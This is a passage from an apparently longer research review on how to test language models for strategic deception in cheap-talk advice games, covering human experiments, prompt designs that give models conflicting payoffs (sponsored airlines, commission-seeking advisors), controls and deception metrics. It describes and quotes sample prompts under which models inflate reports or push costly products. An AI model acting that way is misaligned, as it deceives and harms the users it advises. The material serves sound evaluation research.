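Cai and Wang favour limited strategic thinking, with some noise, as the explanation. They classified the 32 subjects in their 31-round session by what each did as a sender at least 60% of the time. Two told the truth, eight added the bias to the true number, ten sent the top number, four played the best reply to the actual receivers, and eight followed no clear pattern. Averaging across these subjects would suggest moderate inflation, which describes hardly any of them. The same could happen when a tester averages over several models or over many runs of one.

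The classification is less certain than it looks, because always sending the top number and playing the best reply differ in only one of the five states. Cai and Wang also fitted a model in which players understand each other correctly but choose with random error, making mistakes less often when those mistakes would reduce their payoff more. The model produced a correlation of 0.33 between state and message, compared with 0.38 in the data, so random error alone may explain much of the overcommunication.

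The case that people dislike lying goes back to Uri Gneezy's *Deception: The Role of Consequences* (2005). Lafky, Lai and Lim (2022) summarise its two main results in *Preferences vs. Strategic Thinking*. People held back from lying partly because of what the lie would cost the other person. They were also less willing to take a selfish split of the money if they had to lie to get it than if they could simply choose it.

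A person may pass up a selfish gain out of concern for the other person's loss or out of reluctance to lie. Comparing how often people lie to get a selfish split with how often they choose the same split openly, in a dictator game, separates these motives. Suppose, with invented figures, that 60 people in 100 take the selfish split when they can just choose it, but only 30 in 100 will lie to get it. Concern for the other person's loss can explain the 40 who decline in the dictator game, but not the further 30 who decline only when they would have to lie. A tester can give a language model both versions.

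A sender can try to deceive with a true message. Lafky and colleagues cite a 2009 experiment by Matthias Sutter, which used Gneezy's setting and found that a significant share of senders told the truth because they expected the receiver not to believe it. Counting every true message as honest would misclassify these senders.

Lafky and colleagues set out to weigh the explanations against each other, using 240 students in Hong Kong. In their main game the sender sees a colour, blue or green, and says "Blue", "Green" or "either". The receiver then picks X, Y or Z, and the two earn these points:

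| Receiver's pick | Sender's points if blue | Receiver's points if blue | Sender's points if green | Receiver's points if green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 80 | 80 | 30 | 10 |
| Y | 10 | 10 | 10 | 80 |
| Z | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

When the colour is blue, the sender and receiver both want X. When it is green, the receiver wants Y and the sender wants any choice except Y. In equilibrium, the receiver learns nothing from the sender, always picks Z and earns 50. Receivers in the experiment earned 57.6 on average.

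Senders who saw blue said so 93% of the time. Of those who saw green, only 4% said so, while 43% lied and 53% said "either". Senders who had seen green sent 92% of the "either" messages. A receiver who knew this would have picked Y, but the most common response was Z.

Senders were vague much more often in Lafky and colleagues' experiment than in Minozzi and Woon's. This could be because Lafky and colleagues offered vagueness as a ready-made option, or because a sender who had seen green earned most when the receiver stayed unsure. A model choosing from a menu that includes a vague message may therefore give coarser information than it would in free text.

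To find out what people were thinking, Lafky and colleagues put 160 of the students in teams of two. Before choosing, each team member predicted how the other side would behave and wrote out reasons for the teammate to read. The computer then used one member's choice at random, so each had a reason to advise the other well. If their own predictions were right, 85% of senders' messages were the ones that would earn them most. Only 7% of the predictions matched equilibrium. Concern about payoffs appeared in 95% of the written explanations, and a wish to be truthful for its own sake in 6%.

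This evidence suggests that much of the honesty came from self-interest combined with mistaken beliefs about the receiver. The 85% is a little inflated, though, because it includes the blue rounds, in which telling the truth was usually in the advisor's interest. In the green rounds, the figure was 70%.

Two further checks support the same conclusion. Each student later saw two dice rolls and was asked to report the lower one. Higher reports earned more, and lying left nobody worse off. Only 28% reported truthfully, and a student's honesty with the dice was a poor predictor of their honesty in the colour game. Senders also knew whether a given round would count towards the receivers' pay. They sent true messages 81% of the time when it did and 79% when it didn't.

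Lafky and colleagues conclude that strategic thinking is the main cause of overcommunication. They accept that concern for others might matter more at higher stakes, which would fit Gneezy's results. Their method may also have biased this conclusion, since having to predict an opponent's move before choosing probably makes people think more strategically. Among the 80 students who played alone and made no predictions, 17% of messages were "Green", compared with 4% in the teams. Asking a model to reason about the receiver before it writes could have a similar effect.

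Minozzi and Woon also lean towards strategic thinking as the explanation. They argue that a dislike of lying should not depend on whether people type or move a slider, so it can't easily explain why people revealed more when they typed. This argument is not very convincing, because typing a false sentence to somebody may well feel more like lying than moving a slider too far, and Minozzi and Woon themselves allow that the cost of lying could differ between formats. Blume, Lai and Lim say that models of limited reasoning have explained data from these games with considerable success, but their survey deliberately leaves out most of the research on lying that followed Gneezy, so it doesn't settle the question either.

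## Giving a model a conflicting payoff, and the controls it needs

Experimenters can write a conflict of interest into a model's instructions or train it into the weights, and this choice affects what the results can show. They can test the cheap-talk prediction by giving the model a payoff formula and increasing the bias in it. A request to favour certain products is much closer to what an operator would write, but it doesn't allow this test.

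### Ways to create the conflict

The most exact way to give a model a conflicting payoff is to state it as a formula. Hasani Balyani and colleagues' neutral prompt contains the state, both parties' formulas, a value for *b* and an instruction to write one short message. The formulas are those of the Crawford–Sobel game, so the experimenter can calculate each theory's predictions beforehand. But shops do not give their assistants quadratic loss functions, and a model may treat the prompt as a textbook exercise.

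A simpler way to give a model a conflicting payoff is to use a table of points. In *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (Taylor and Bergen, 2025), 18 models played games with two options per player and could write freely to the other player. The messages were about the model's own choice rather than a fact about the world, so this isn't quite advice, but the design has some useful controls.

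The experimenter can also ask the model to favour some products. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, set up a flight-booking assistant with a system prompt that named three sponsoring airlines. One version of the prompt reads "Please prioritize displaying flights from the following sponsoring airlines". The model then received a customer's request and two flights, a sponsored one at $1,200 to $1,500 and an unsponsored one at $500 to $699. This setup is realistic, but the system prompt doesn't specify how much the sponsor's interest should count, so there is no value of *b* from which to derive a prediction.

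In a follow-up, Wu and colleagues quantified the booking company's payoff by adding a sentence saying that it would receive 1, 10 or 20% of the price of a sponsored ticket. On a $1,350 ticket, that is $13.50, $135 or $270. A customer who buys that ticket but could have flown for $600 loses $750, far more than the company earns even at the highest rate. The commission goes to the company, so it gives the model a motive only if the model adopts the company's interest as its own.

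A role can give the model a goal that the receiver doesn't see. In *The Point of No Return*, Merrill and Srivastava (2026) tell a model that it is "a self-interested commission-based financial advisor" whose goal is to maximize total commissions. In their example, it can recommend products that pay it $0, $120 or $3,500, and the $3,500 product has the lowest expected return and the highest volatility. Recommending that product counts as deceptive, so nobody has to judge the wording. However, a role may also lead the model to act out a stock character, in this case the "self-interested" advisor that the prompt describes.

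Finally, the experimenter can reward the model during training whenever the receiver's action comes closer to the sender's target. Hasani Balyani and colleagues cite simulations by Condorelli and Furlan in which agents learned the Crawford–Sobel game by trial and error and tended to reveal less as the bias grew, but those agents were not language models. A trained payoff doesn't depend on whether the model acts on an instruction, but training costs more than prompting and may change more than the model's goal. Wu and colleagues list their reliance on prompting alone as a limitation.

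### On/off or graded conflict

Taylor and Bergen compare a competitive game with a cooperative one, in which both players can earn their maximum together, and with one in which every outcome pays zero. This tests only the presence or absence of conflict, so it can show that conflict matters, but not how behaviour changes as conflict grows. If a model inflates by 0.12 at *b* = 0.12 and by nothing at *b* = 0, it may be adding its bias, or it may add 0.12 whenever there is any conflict. Testing *b* = 0.01, 0.04 and 0.08 as well would show which.

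The range of biases tested also matters. Hasani Balyani and colleagues stop at 0.12, so their experiment can't show what models do at 0.25 and above, where the theory predicts babbling (messages that carry no information) but human senders still revealed some information.

### What the receiver knows

The cheap-talk predictions assume that the receiver knows *b* and that the sender knows this. Hasani Balyani and colleagues do not specify in their prompts whether the receiver knows *b*, so the partition equilibrium may be the wrong benchmark for their models.

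In the more realistic designs, the receiver can't see the sender's motive. Merrill and Srivastava's investor sees each product's general risk and liquidity but not the commissions. An experimenter could tell the sender in one prompt that the receiver knows *b* and in another that it doesn't, then compare the messages. A sender that inflates by the same amount in both cases probably isn't reasoning much about the receiver.

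### Who receives the message

A statistical rule takes few resources to apply, and anyone can rerun it on the same messages. It measures how much information those messages contain, but as Hasani Balyani and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't represent any particular reader's beliefs.

A second model can reply and revise its judgment during the conversation, as Merrill and Srivastava's investor does. Its weaknesses affect the results, since a gullible investor weakens the advisor's incentive to be careful. Only human receivers can show whether the advice misleads people, but they are slow and expensive to recruit. Wu and colleagues use no receiver. They score the assistant's reply and, when calculating costs, assume that the customer buys whatever the assistant recommends.

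### One round or many

*The Confidence Game* (2026) cites a 1985 result by Joel Sobel that senders may be more honest when a game is repeated, because they want to build credibility.

Merrill and Srivastava's advisor meets its investor once a month. Each time, the investor either follows the recommendation or pays for an audit, which brings a second opinion and costs the advisor its commission. The example prompt gives an audit probability of 0.40. If that probability is the same for every recommendation, the $3,500 commission has an expected value of $2,100 and the $120 commission has one of $72. The audit risk reduces both by the same proportion, so it gives the advisor no reason to be honest that month. Honesty can benefit the advisor only later, through its reputation score. Audits also let the investor check the advice, so the setup is no longer pure cheap talk.

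Each call to a model starts afresh, so the prompt has to describe any earlier rounds. *CoopEval* (2026), which tests cooperation rather than advice, has one prompt in which the model plays the same players repeatedly and another in which new players can see its past choices. Both give an 80% chance of a further round, or four more on average. Using both prompts would separate the effect of possible retaliation from that of reputation.

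However, such incentives may have little effect on a model. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026), which designs reputation penalties for model sellers, points out that a language model is sensitive to wording and isn't the rational player the theory assumes. So a penalty that would deter a rational seller may not change what the model does.

### Ruling out duller explanations

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. The ape researchers relied on striking anecdotes and didn't ask what a more mundane explanation would predict. When Herb Terrace recorded and counted his chimpanzee Nim's signs, he found that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting them. Experimenters can cue language models just as easily.

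A zero-bias condition reveals false messages that the model would have written without a conflict. If reports are 0.03 too high at *b* = 0, only the inflation beyond 0.03 at *b* = 0.12 can be due to the conflict. The condition also tests the measuring instrument. Hasani Balyani and colleagues decided in advance that their statistical receiver would fail this test if it explained less than 80% of the variation in the state at zero bias.

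Taylor and Bergen add a placebo. Normally the model chooses and writes its message, and then the other player chooses. In the placebo version the other player has already chosen, so the message can't influence anything. A model that misreports just as often in this version is probably following a habit rather than trying to gain something.

A comprehension test guards against the opposite mistake, crediting a model with honesty when it hasn't understood that lying would raise its payoff. Hasani Balyani and colleagues gave models a state and a bias *b* and asked for both parties' ideal actions. They aimed for 95% correct and counted anything below 90% as a failure. Their four original models got 39 of 60 right (65%). Llama-3.3-70B made most of the errors, but the other three still failed, with 38 of 45 (84%). Even a perfect score would show only that a model can add *b* to the state, not that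 it can work out a good strategy.

Models also break format rules, for example by adding an explanation when the prompt asks for the message alone. Dropping these replies can bias the results, because the explanation may reveal the model's motive. An output-format threshold sets the rate of violations above which the problem is too large to ignore. Hasani Balyani and colleagues set theirs at 10% before collecting data, and left Llama-3.3-70B, at 16.4%, out of their pooled figures. Setting the threshold in advance prevents experimenters from choosing one that excludes an inconvenient model.

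Rewording the prompt tests whether a result depends on one phrase. Wu and colleagues tried two alternatives, one asking the assistant to guide customers towards sponsors' flights and one citing company guidelines that favour them. Neither detectably changed the average rate of sponsored recommendations (p = 0.90 and p = 0.66), though individual models could have shifted in opposite directions. Taylor and Bergen instead varied the order of the information, using each of 48 orderings three times.

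To control for brand preferences, Wu and colleagues drew the sponsors at random from 23 airlines for each trial. If Emirates were always the sponsor, a model that already favored Emirates would appear to be serving the company. Randomizing the sponsor doesn't control for price, because the sponsored flight was always the expensive one and a model might treat a high price as a sign of quality. Showing the same two prices without any sponsor would detect this effect.

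### Stating a payoff or ordering its pursuit

Consider two prompts for the product worth 0.40:

> The state is 0.40, which is also the receiver's best action. Your payoff is highest if the receiver acts on 0.52. Send one message.

> The state is 0.40, which is also the receiver's best action. Your payoff is highest if the receiver acts on 0.52. Your objective is to maximize your own payoff. Send one message.

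If a model answers "0.52" to the first prompt, it is pursuing a payoff that the prompt only mentioned. The same answer to the second prompt may reflect obedience to instructions as well as inclination. Summerfield and colleagues distinguish propensity, the tendency to attempt something, from capability, which a model may show only when instructed.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a model inflates 30 messages in 100 under the first prompt and 80 under the second. The order in the second prompt accounts for the extra 50. The 30 may still overstate the model's inclination to inflate, because the phrase "your payoff" already suggests that the model should pursue it. Honest replies are stronger evidence of honesty under the second prompt, since a model that still writes "0.40" does so despite the order.

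An honesty frame, which is a prompt that asks the model to be accurate, helps to separate inability from unwillingness. If the model is still inaccurate, the conflicting payoff probably isn't the cause. Taylor and Bergen use the reminder "Remember that lying is morally wrong".

Hasani Balyani and colleagues' three frames differ by more than one sentence. The payoff-maximizing frame replaces the formulas with a plain statement of what each side wants. The honesty frame casts the model as an advisor and leaves out the receiver's payoff. They found almost no difference in results between these two frames, but if they had, it would have been hard to say which change caused it.

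The distinction between stating a payoff and ordering the model to pursue it also matters in realistic designs. Merrill and Srivastava say they never prompt deception. They don't ask for lies, but they do order the advisor to maximize commissions. Wu and colleagues consider their sponsorship request a suggestion, so they attribute a refusal to the model's own default. That seems fair, but a model that complies may only be following its system prompt, as it was trained to do. Permission can also affect the results. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) reports more deception in a sustainability game when the prompt explicitly allowed it.

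### How many calls are enough

Hasani Balyani and colleagues' planned run multiplies out as

4 models × 5 biases × 3 frames × 200 states = 12,000 calls

The design has 60 cells, one for each combination of model, bias and frame. At 200 messages per cell, it needs 12,000 calls, and 2,400 of them are for the zero-bias control. Running every cell both with and without a statement that the receiver knows *b* would double the total to 24,000.

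The number of replies per cell determines how small a difference the experiment can detect. If a fraction *p* of *n* replies is deceptive, the standard error of that fraction is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which is largest at *p* = 0.5. Merrill and Srivastava work this out for their samples of 50 and get 0.071. The same formula gives the other rows:

| Replies per estimate | Study | Largest standard error | Difference needed between two estimates |
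|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Merrill and Srivastava | 0.071 | 0.20 |
| 100 | Wu and colleagues | 0.050 | 0.14 |
| 144 | Taylor and Bergen | 0.042 | 0.12 |
| 200 | Hasani Balyani and colleagues | 0.035 | 0.10 |

(The last column uses the usual 95% standard and treats the two samples as independent.)

Numerical reports allow finer comparisons than yes-or-no labels. If a model's inflation varies from message to message with a standard deviation of 0.05, the average over 200 messages has a standard error of about 0.0035, small enough to detect a bias of 0.01.

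Hasani Balyani and colleagues reuse the same 200 states in every cell. If each cell drew its own states, one model might get more products near the top of the scale, where there is little room to inflate, and so look more honest. They also keep randomness in the replies as low as possible, so asking about 200 different states is more useful than asking repeatedly about a few. The 12,000 calls cover only four models, so they provide little evidence about others.

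### Checking a published study

- Read the prompts themselves. Words such as "maximize", "self-interested" and "favour" may request the behaviour that the study then reports.
- Look for a numerical bias at several levels. Without one, the study can't show what happens as the conflict grows.
- See whether the prompt says what the receiver knows. If it doesn't, a comparison with the cheap-talk equilibrium is only a rough guide.
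- Ask who acted on the messages. A statistical rule can't show that advice misled anyone.
- Find the condition without a conflict, and check that the products and prices in it are the same.
- Check whether the experimenters assigned sponsors at random and tried more than one wording.
- Look up the comprehension scores and the number of discarded replies for each model, not just the averages.
- Compare the reported difference with the number of replies behind it. A gap of 5 percentage points between two groups of 100 could easily be chance.
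- Separate planned results from later additions. Hasani Balyani and colleagues made 27,569 further calls after their planned run, including all those to reasoning models, and label them as extensions.

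## Measuring how far messages inform and mislead

An experimenter can measure how much an advisor's messages reveal about the state, how far they move the receiver's beliefs or actions away from the truth, and whether they are false. These measures often give different results. A calibrated receiver still gets the exact value from the false "0.52" in the opening case. True statements can also mislead. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a seller who truthfully mentions that a house has many bathrooms. A buyer who needs many bedrooms assumes that it has those too, and goes to view a house that doesn't.

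A study that reports only one measure can therefore make the same advisor look good or bad, depending on the measure. The advisor that always adds 0.12 scores near the maximum for information and zero for literal truth.

### How much the messages reveal

Hasani Balyani and colleagues measure information with their statistical receiver. They split a sender's messages into five parts, fit the receiver on four and test it on the fifth, and repeat this until every part has been used for testing. Testing on held-out messages prevents the receiver from doing well just by memorizing.

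The simplest measure is the receiver's loss, the average of (*a* − *ω*)² over all messages. For example, if three products are worth 0.10, 0.40 and 0.90, and the sender says only whether each is above 0.26, the receiver acts on 0.13, 0.63 and 0.63. The squared errors are 0.0009, 0.0529 and 0.0729, and their average is 0.042.

Normalized mutual information measures how much the messages narrow down the state. Hasani Balyani and colleagues divide the scale into 20 equal bins, and sort both the states and the receiver's actions into them. If *p*(*r*, *c*) is the share of messages with the state in bin *r* and the action in bin *c*, and *p*(*r*) and *p*(*c*) are the shares for each bin separately, then

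*I* = Σ *p*(*r*, *c*) · log [ *p*(*r*, *c*) / (*p*(*r*) · *p*(*c*)) ]

They divide *I* by *H* = −Σ *p*(*r*) · log *p*(*r*), the uncertainty about the state's bin before any message. With 20 equally likely bins, *H* is log 20, or about 3.00. Full revelation scores 1 and babbling scores 0, although a babbling sender can score slightly above 0 by chance in a small sample.

Suppose a sender says only whether the state is below or above 0.25. "Below" leaves 5 possible bins and an uncertainty of log 5 = 1.61. "Above" leaves 15 bins and log 15 = 2.71. The first message comes up a quarter of the time, so the average remaining uncertainty is 0.25 × 1.61 + 0.75 × 2.71 = 2.43. The messages have removed about 0.56 out of 3.00, for a score of 0.19. (The equilibrium at *b* = 0.12 has its cut-off at 0.26 and scores 0.183.)

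Although the score is only 0.18, those two messages reduce the receiver's average loss by 58%, from 0.0833 to 0.0352, so the two measures are worth reading together. Neither measure depends on what the messages literally claim, so a sender who always reported 1 minus the state would also score 1.

The partition count estimates how many intervals a sender distinguishes. The experimenter plots the receiver's actions against the true states and fits a staircase to them. A sender in the two-interval equilibrium produces two steps, at 0.13 and 0.63. If a sender names exact values, the plot is a straight slope and the count rises to the highest number the software allows. Hasani Balyani and colleagues set that limit at ten, so a count of ten means ten or more intervals.

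Extra steps never worsen the fit, so the method has to charge for each one. It picks the number of steps *K* that minimizes

SSE(*K*) + *λ* · *K* · log *T*

where SSE is the sum of squared distances between the actions and the staircase, *T* is the number of messages, and *λ* sets the size of the charge. Hasani Balyani and colleagues say a sender over-reveals if the count exceeds the equilibrium's *N*. As a second test, they check whether normalized mutual information exceeds the equilibrium's score by more than 0.05.

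### Two errors in the cheap-talk benchmark

Hasani Balyani and colleagues set this charge and the rule for turning messages into actions before collecting any data, and both turned out to be wrong.

They had set *λ* to 1. With 200 messages, each step then costs log 200, or about 5.3. But the actions all lie between 0 and 1, so the squared errors add up to only about 17 even when the staircase is completely flat. For a sender who names the exact state every time, the sums come out like this:

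| Steps | Squared error | Charge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.7 | 5.3 | 22.0 |
| 2 | 4.2 | 10.6 | 14.8 |
| 3 | 1.9 | 15.9 | 17.7 |
| 7 | 0.3 | 37.1 | 37.4 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 53.0 | 53.1 |

The two-step fit wins even though the sender reveals everything. It also wins for a sender who plays the seven-interval equilibrium perfectly. Seven steps fit that sender's messages with no error but score 37.1, while two steps score about 14, and the lower score wins. The count could therefore never exceed 2, whatever the messages contained. Since the most informative equilibrium has at least two intervals at every positive bias in the study, the main test for over-revelation could never have come out positive. At *b* = 0.12, where theory predicts exactly two intervals, the faulty count would have looked like a confirmation.

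The underlying mistake is that the effect of the penalty depends on the scale's units. If the scale had run from 0 to 100, the squared errors would have been 10,000 times larger and the same penalty would hardly have mattered. Hasani Balyani and colleagues now divide the squared error by an estimate of the noise, based on the differences between neighbouring actions. They also require the method to pass three checks on artificial senders. It must find the right number of intervals, give or take one, for a perfect equilibrium sender, it must find a single step for a babbling sender, and its answers must not change when *λ* varies over a reasonable range. The original penalty fails the first check, while the corrected version passes all three for any *λ* from 2 to 16.

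The second error was in the decoder, the part of the program that acts as the receiver. It took the first number in each message and fitted one straight line to predict the states from those numbers. This works when senders write bare numbers such as "0.0592", as they nearly always did in the planned run. Hasani Balyani and colleagues later added a prompt that included the number of intervals in the equilibrium. Some messages were still bare numbers, but others read "The state is in [0.51, 0.74]", which the decoder reduced to 0.51, or "Interval 7", which it reduced to 7.0.

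A single line fits such a mixture badly. Suppose most of the numbers lie between 0 and 0.74 and the rest are 7s that go with states around 0.87. The line must also fit the 7s, so it becomes nearly flat. Messages of "0.02" and "0.74" then lead to actions only about 0.05 apart, and almost all the information in the messages is lost in decoding.

The scoring error was largest where the sender had performed best. With *b* = 0.01, GPT-5.5 stated the exact seven-interval partition, to six decimals, in 80% of its 200 messages, but the program gave it a partition count of 2 and a normalized mutual information of 0.170. The corrected decoder handles each kind of message separately. It converts a stated interval to its midpoint, fits a line only to stated values, and assigns a label such as "Interval 7" the average state across the other messages with that label. With this decoder, GPT-5.5 gets a partition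 count of 6 and a normalized mutual information of 0.540, compared with 0.529 for the equilibrium itself.

The zero-bias control could have caught this, but Hasani Balyani and colleagues used the new prompt only at positive biases, so the control contained none of the new message forms. Such a control can detect only errors that can occur in its own messages. The control did expose a flaw in a different decoder, which used only sentence embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text). That decoder could not recover the value of a written number, so it made nearly complete revelation look like babbling.

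Hasani Balyani and colleagues now also score the raw text. A fixed search pattern extracts any interval that a message states. The program then checks whether the interval belongs to the equilibrium partition, to within 0.005, and whether the true state lies inside it. This check doesn't use a fitted model, so a bad fit cannot distort it. They argue that any benchmark whose main result depends on a fitted decoder must include such a check.

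That seems right, but scoring the raw text can also miss information. "Interval 7" contains no endpoints, so it counts as stating no interval, even though a receiver who has learned the numbering gets the same information from it as from the endpoints. The raw text shows what a message claims, while the decoder estimates what a reader could learn from it. A large gap between the two is a good reason to read some of the messages.

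Other experiments on conflicted advice have had similar problems. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated four earlier experiments on sponsored recommendations and found three implementation failures that produced no error message and that the original paper's description did not rule out.

### How far the messages mislead

If a sender writes numbers, the experimenter can fit a straight line to them:

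reported number = *α* + *β* · *ω*

If a sender adds 0.12 to the true value of each product, it reports 0.32, 0.52 and 0.72 for products worth 0.20, 0.40 and 0.60, which gives a slope *β* of 1 and an intercept *α* of 0.12. Reporting 0.70 for every product gives a slope of 0 and an intercept of 0.70.

The intercept measures inflation only when the slope is close to 1. For example, a sender might write "about 0.13" for every product below 0.26 and "about 0.63" for every other product. These reports are right on average, but the fitted line has a slope of only 0.58, so its intercept is 0.21.

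When the advice is a choice between products, the usual measure is the rate of harmful recommendations. *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026) starts with sets of options in which one is known to be best, and adds a biasing cue to a worse one. Its rate is

(cases in which the model picks the worse option with the cue) / (all cases)

If the model picks that option in 35 cases out of 100, the rate is 0.35. The tester also needs to run the same cases without the cue. If the model picks the option 10 times without it, the bias accounts for only the other 25. The rate also counts overpaying by $10 the same as overpaying by $750, so weighting each bad recommendation by its cost gives a better idea of the harm.

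### Belief misalignment

An advisor who writes sentences may never state a number or name a winner. Abdulhai and colleagues therefore measure what the listener ends up believing. They describe the world as a list of facts, each true (1) or false (0), and ask a language model in the role of the listener what it believes about each one. If *φ* is the list of true values, *b*⁰ the listener's beliefs at the start, *b*ⁿ its beliefs at the end and *n* the number of messages from the speaker, then

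belief misalignment = (1/*n*) · ( Σ|*φ*ᵢ − *b*ⁿᵢ| − Σ|*φ*ᵢ − *b*⁰ᵢ| )

A positive value means that the listener has moved away from the truth. In one example from Abdulhai and colleagues, a house is big and quiet and has a backyard, but it has no garage or basement. The buyer at first believes the house has all five features and so is wrong about two. An honest seller corrects both beliefs. They count three updates, so the score is (0 − 2)/3 = −0.67.

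Abdulhai and colleagues show why such a measure is useful with another example, in which a support agent is selling a laptop that is heavy, has a short battery life and lacks a touchscreen. When the customer asks about a touchscreen, the agent praises the "vibrant, responsive panel". The customer ends up wrong about all three features, although a model judge finds no deceptive message in the conversation. The conversation scores 0.6, which appears to be three wrong beliefs out of five, but the formula also requires the customer's initial beliefs, which the example doesn't include.

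To see which measure best matches human judgment, 20 people rated 60 conversations for deceptiveness on a scale from 1 to 5. The abstract mentions five established metrics, but the comparison covers four:

| Measure | What it records | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Belief misalignment | Change in the distance between the listener's beliefs and the truth | 0.788 |
| Deceptive regret | How much the listener's beliefs change, in any direction | 0.738 |
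| Deception count | Share of messages that a model judge calls deceptive | 0.672 |
| Falsehood count | Share of messages that a model judge calls false | 0.609 |
| Deception rating | A model judge's average rating from 1 to 5 | 0.584 |

Belief misalignment ranked first at 0.788, but on only 60 conversations. If each conversation counts as one data point, the 95% range runs from about 0.67 to 0.87, so its lead over deceptive regret could easily be chance. A better reason to prefer belief misalignment is that deceptive regret gives the honest house seller a score of 2, on a scale that mostly runs from 0 to 2.5, because the buyer's beliefs changed a lot as they became more accurate.

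The weak point is the model that plays the listener, because its failure to keep track of a conversation can add to the score. In an example about a charity, Abdulhai and colleagues attribute a score of 0.25 to the fundraiser never mentioning that the charity has helped fewer than 100 children or that it lacks a committed team. But the donor was already wrong about both facts before the fundraiser wrote anything, so those false beliefs add nothing to the score. The whole 0.25 comes from the last reading of the donor's beliefs, when the donor wrongly concludes that the charity has high overheads and stops believing in a planned community kitchen that the fundraiser has promoted throughout. In a similar example about nutrition, half of a score of 0.33 comes from a patient who no longer believes that exercise helps, although the nutritionist recommended it.

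Abdulhai and colleagues report scores converted to a scale from 0 to 1, and say that raw scores in the house task mostly lie between −1 and 0.5. If the conversion maps that range linearly onto the new scale, a raw score of 0, which means the seller changed no beliefs, becomes 0.67. The task's average score of 0.42 would then mean that buyers ended up closer to the truth on average, which is hard to reconcile with calling it deception. Anyone using the measure should report the raw score, including its sign.

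The listener is not told to suspect the speaker, so the scores measure how the messages affect a fairly credulous listener. A more suspicious listener would change its beliefs less, and the same messages would score as less deceptive.

### Whether a message is false

In a number game, researchers can check whether a report is false just by comparing it with the state. Taylor and Bergen similarly test messages about the model's own choice by comparing the action the model announces with the one it has already picked or goes on to pick.

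Sentences about the world are harder, because a model may write something false out of ignorance. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) deals with this in a benchmark of customer-service cases called KnownLieBench. In one case, a customer is entitled to a refund to their card and the company would rather keep the money. Before the conversation, the experimenters ask the model a neutral question about what the customer is owed. They score the conversation for lies only if the model answers correctly. The deception rate is then

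(1/*D*) · Σ (conversations with a lie in domain *d* / conversations scored in domain *d*)

where *D* is the number of domains, such as airline refunds or billing disputes. If a model lies in 4 of 8 conversations in one domain and in 0 of 4 in another, its rate is (0.5 + 0)/2 = 0.25. Pooling all 12 conversations would give 0.33.

The benchmark also measures how often lies succeed. In most domains, a lie succeeds if the customer fails to catch it and the company withholds what it owes. The experimenters take the outcome from the refund system's records, so a model that only claims to have issued a refund is not counted as having issued one. The success rate can be unreliable because each setting has at most 64 scored conversations. If a model lies in 5% of them, the rate is calculated from about three lies.

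The knowledge check covers only the customer's entitlement, so it cannot show whether a model knew that a fee or deadline it mentioned did not exist. For those claims, the experimenters compare the model's behaviour with its behaviour in an honest control, where it has no incentive to lie. An invented laboratory ranking, as in the opening case, would need the same comparison.

### Model judges

Reading thousands of messages takes a long time, so experimenters often have another language model label them. To test such a judge, they usually compare its labels with people's labels and calculate Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

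*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of labels on which the two agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If each calls 10 messages in 100 deceptive and they agree on 90 of the 100, *p*ₑ is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82 and *κ* is only 0.44. When deception is rare, 90% agreement is not much better than chance. Researchers conventionally call values from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and higher ones "almost perfect".

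Agreement seems to depend on how much the judge has to infer. In Taylor and Bergen's study, the judge only had to identify which of two actions a message announced. In *LH-Deception* (2025), the judge checks long interactions for deception. In *Lies We Can See* (2026), a judge identifies 23 kinds of deceptive act in the logs of a game with a hidden impostor, which requires guessing the impostor's intent.

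| Study | Model judge | Agreement with people (*κ*) |
|---|---|---|
| Taylor and Bergen | GPT-4o mini | 0.898 |
| *LH-Deception* | The study's own auditor model | 0.732 |
| *Lies We Can See* | Qwen3.6-27B | 0.709 |

The judges and materials differ, so the ranking is only suggestive. The figure for *LH-Deception* is also less certain than its 155 labelled rounds imply, because those rounds come from just 10 interactions. That study's auditor reports more deception when given the full history than when given a single step. Finding more deception doesn't necessarily make the auditor more accurate, although *LH-Deception* presents the result as support for using the full history.

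People also disagree with one another. In *Lies We Can See*, agreement between two human annotators was 0.792, not far above the model's 0.709. Two experts who labelled 600 responses for *DECOR* (2026) reached an agreement of 0.836 overall but only 0.554 on the responses about education. No judge can agree closely with both experts where they disagree this often.

Even a high kappa leaves many labelling errors in a large study. Taylor and Bergen's human and model labellers disagreed on 846 of 12,960 messages. A second person then labelled the disputed messages, agreeing with the first person on 611 and with the model on 223. All three disagreed on the remaining 12, which Taylor and Bergen dropped. This procedure would have missed cases where the first person and the model made the same mistake.

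Checking one model's labels against another's is a weaker test. For *Confidently Deceptive* (2026), three other models relabelled 600 of the responses that the study's judge had labelled. Their agreement with the judge ranged from 0.39 to 0.63, so the reported amount of deception depends a good deal on which model does the labelling. The two strongest of the other models agreed with each other at 0.80, but they could be making the same mistakes.

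False alarms matter most when deception is rare. The judge in *Confidently Deceptive* flagged 89% of the responses that people called deceptive and 11% of those that they called non-deceptive, leaving aside the unclear ones. Suppose a judge with these error rates labels 1,000 messages of which 50 are deceptive. It correctly flags about 45 of them and wrongly flags about 105 others, so it reports a deception rate of 15% when the true rate is 5%. If the error rates are known, the experimenter can correct for them:

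true rate = (reported rate − 0.11) / (0.89 − 0.11)

The error rates may not carry over to new material, though, so an honest control is a useful safeguard. If a judge raises false alarms 11% of the time, a model that never lies will still appear to lie in about 11% of conversations. The same would happen in the honest control, so comparing the two conditions would remove most of the error. This works only if the judge makes the same mistakes in both conditions. KnownLieBench therefore hides the advisor's private instructions from the judge, so that the judge's labels can't depend on knowing which advisor had a reason to lie. It also counts a false claim only if the judge quotes the advisor's exact words, which rules out claims the judge made up.

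## Model senders with a numeric bias

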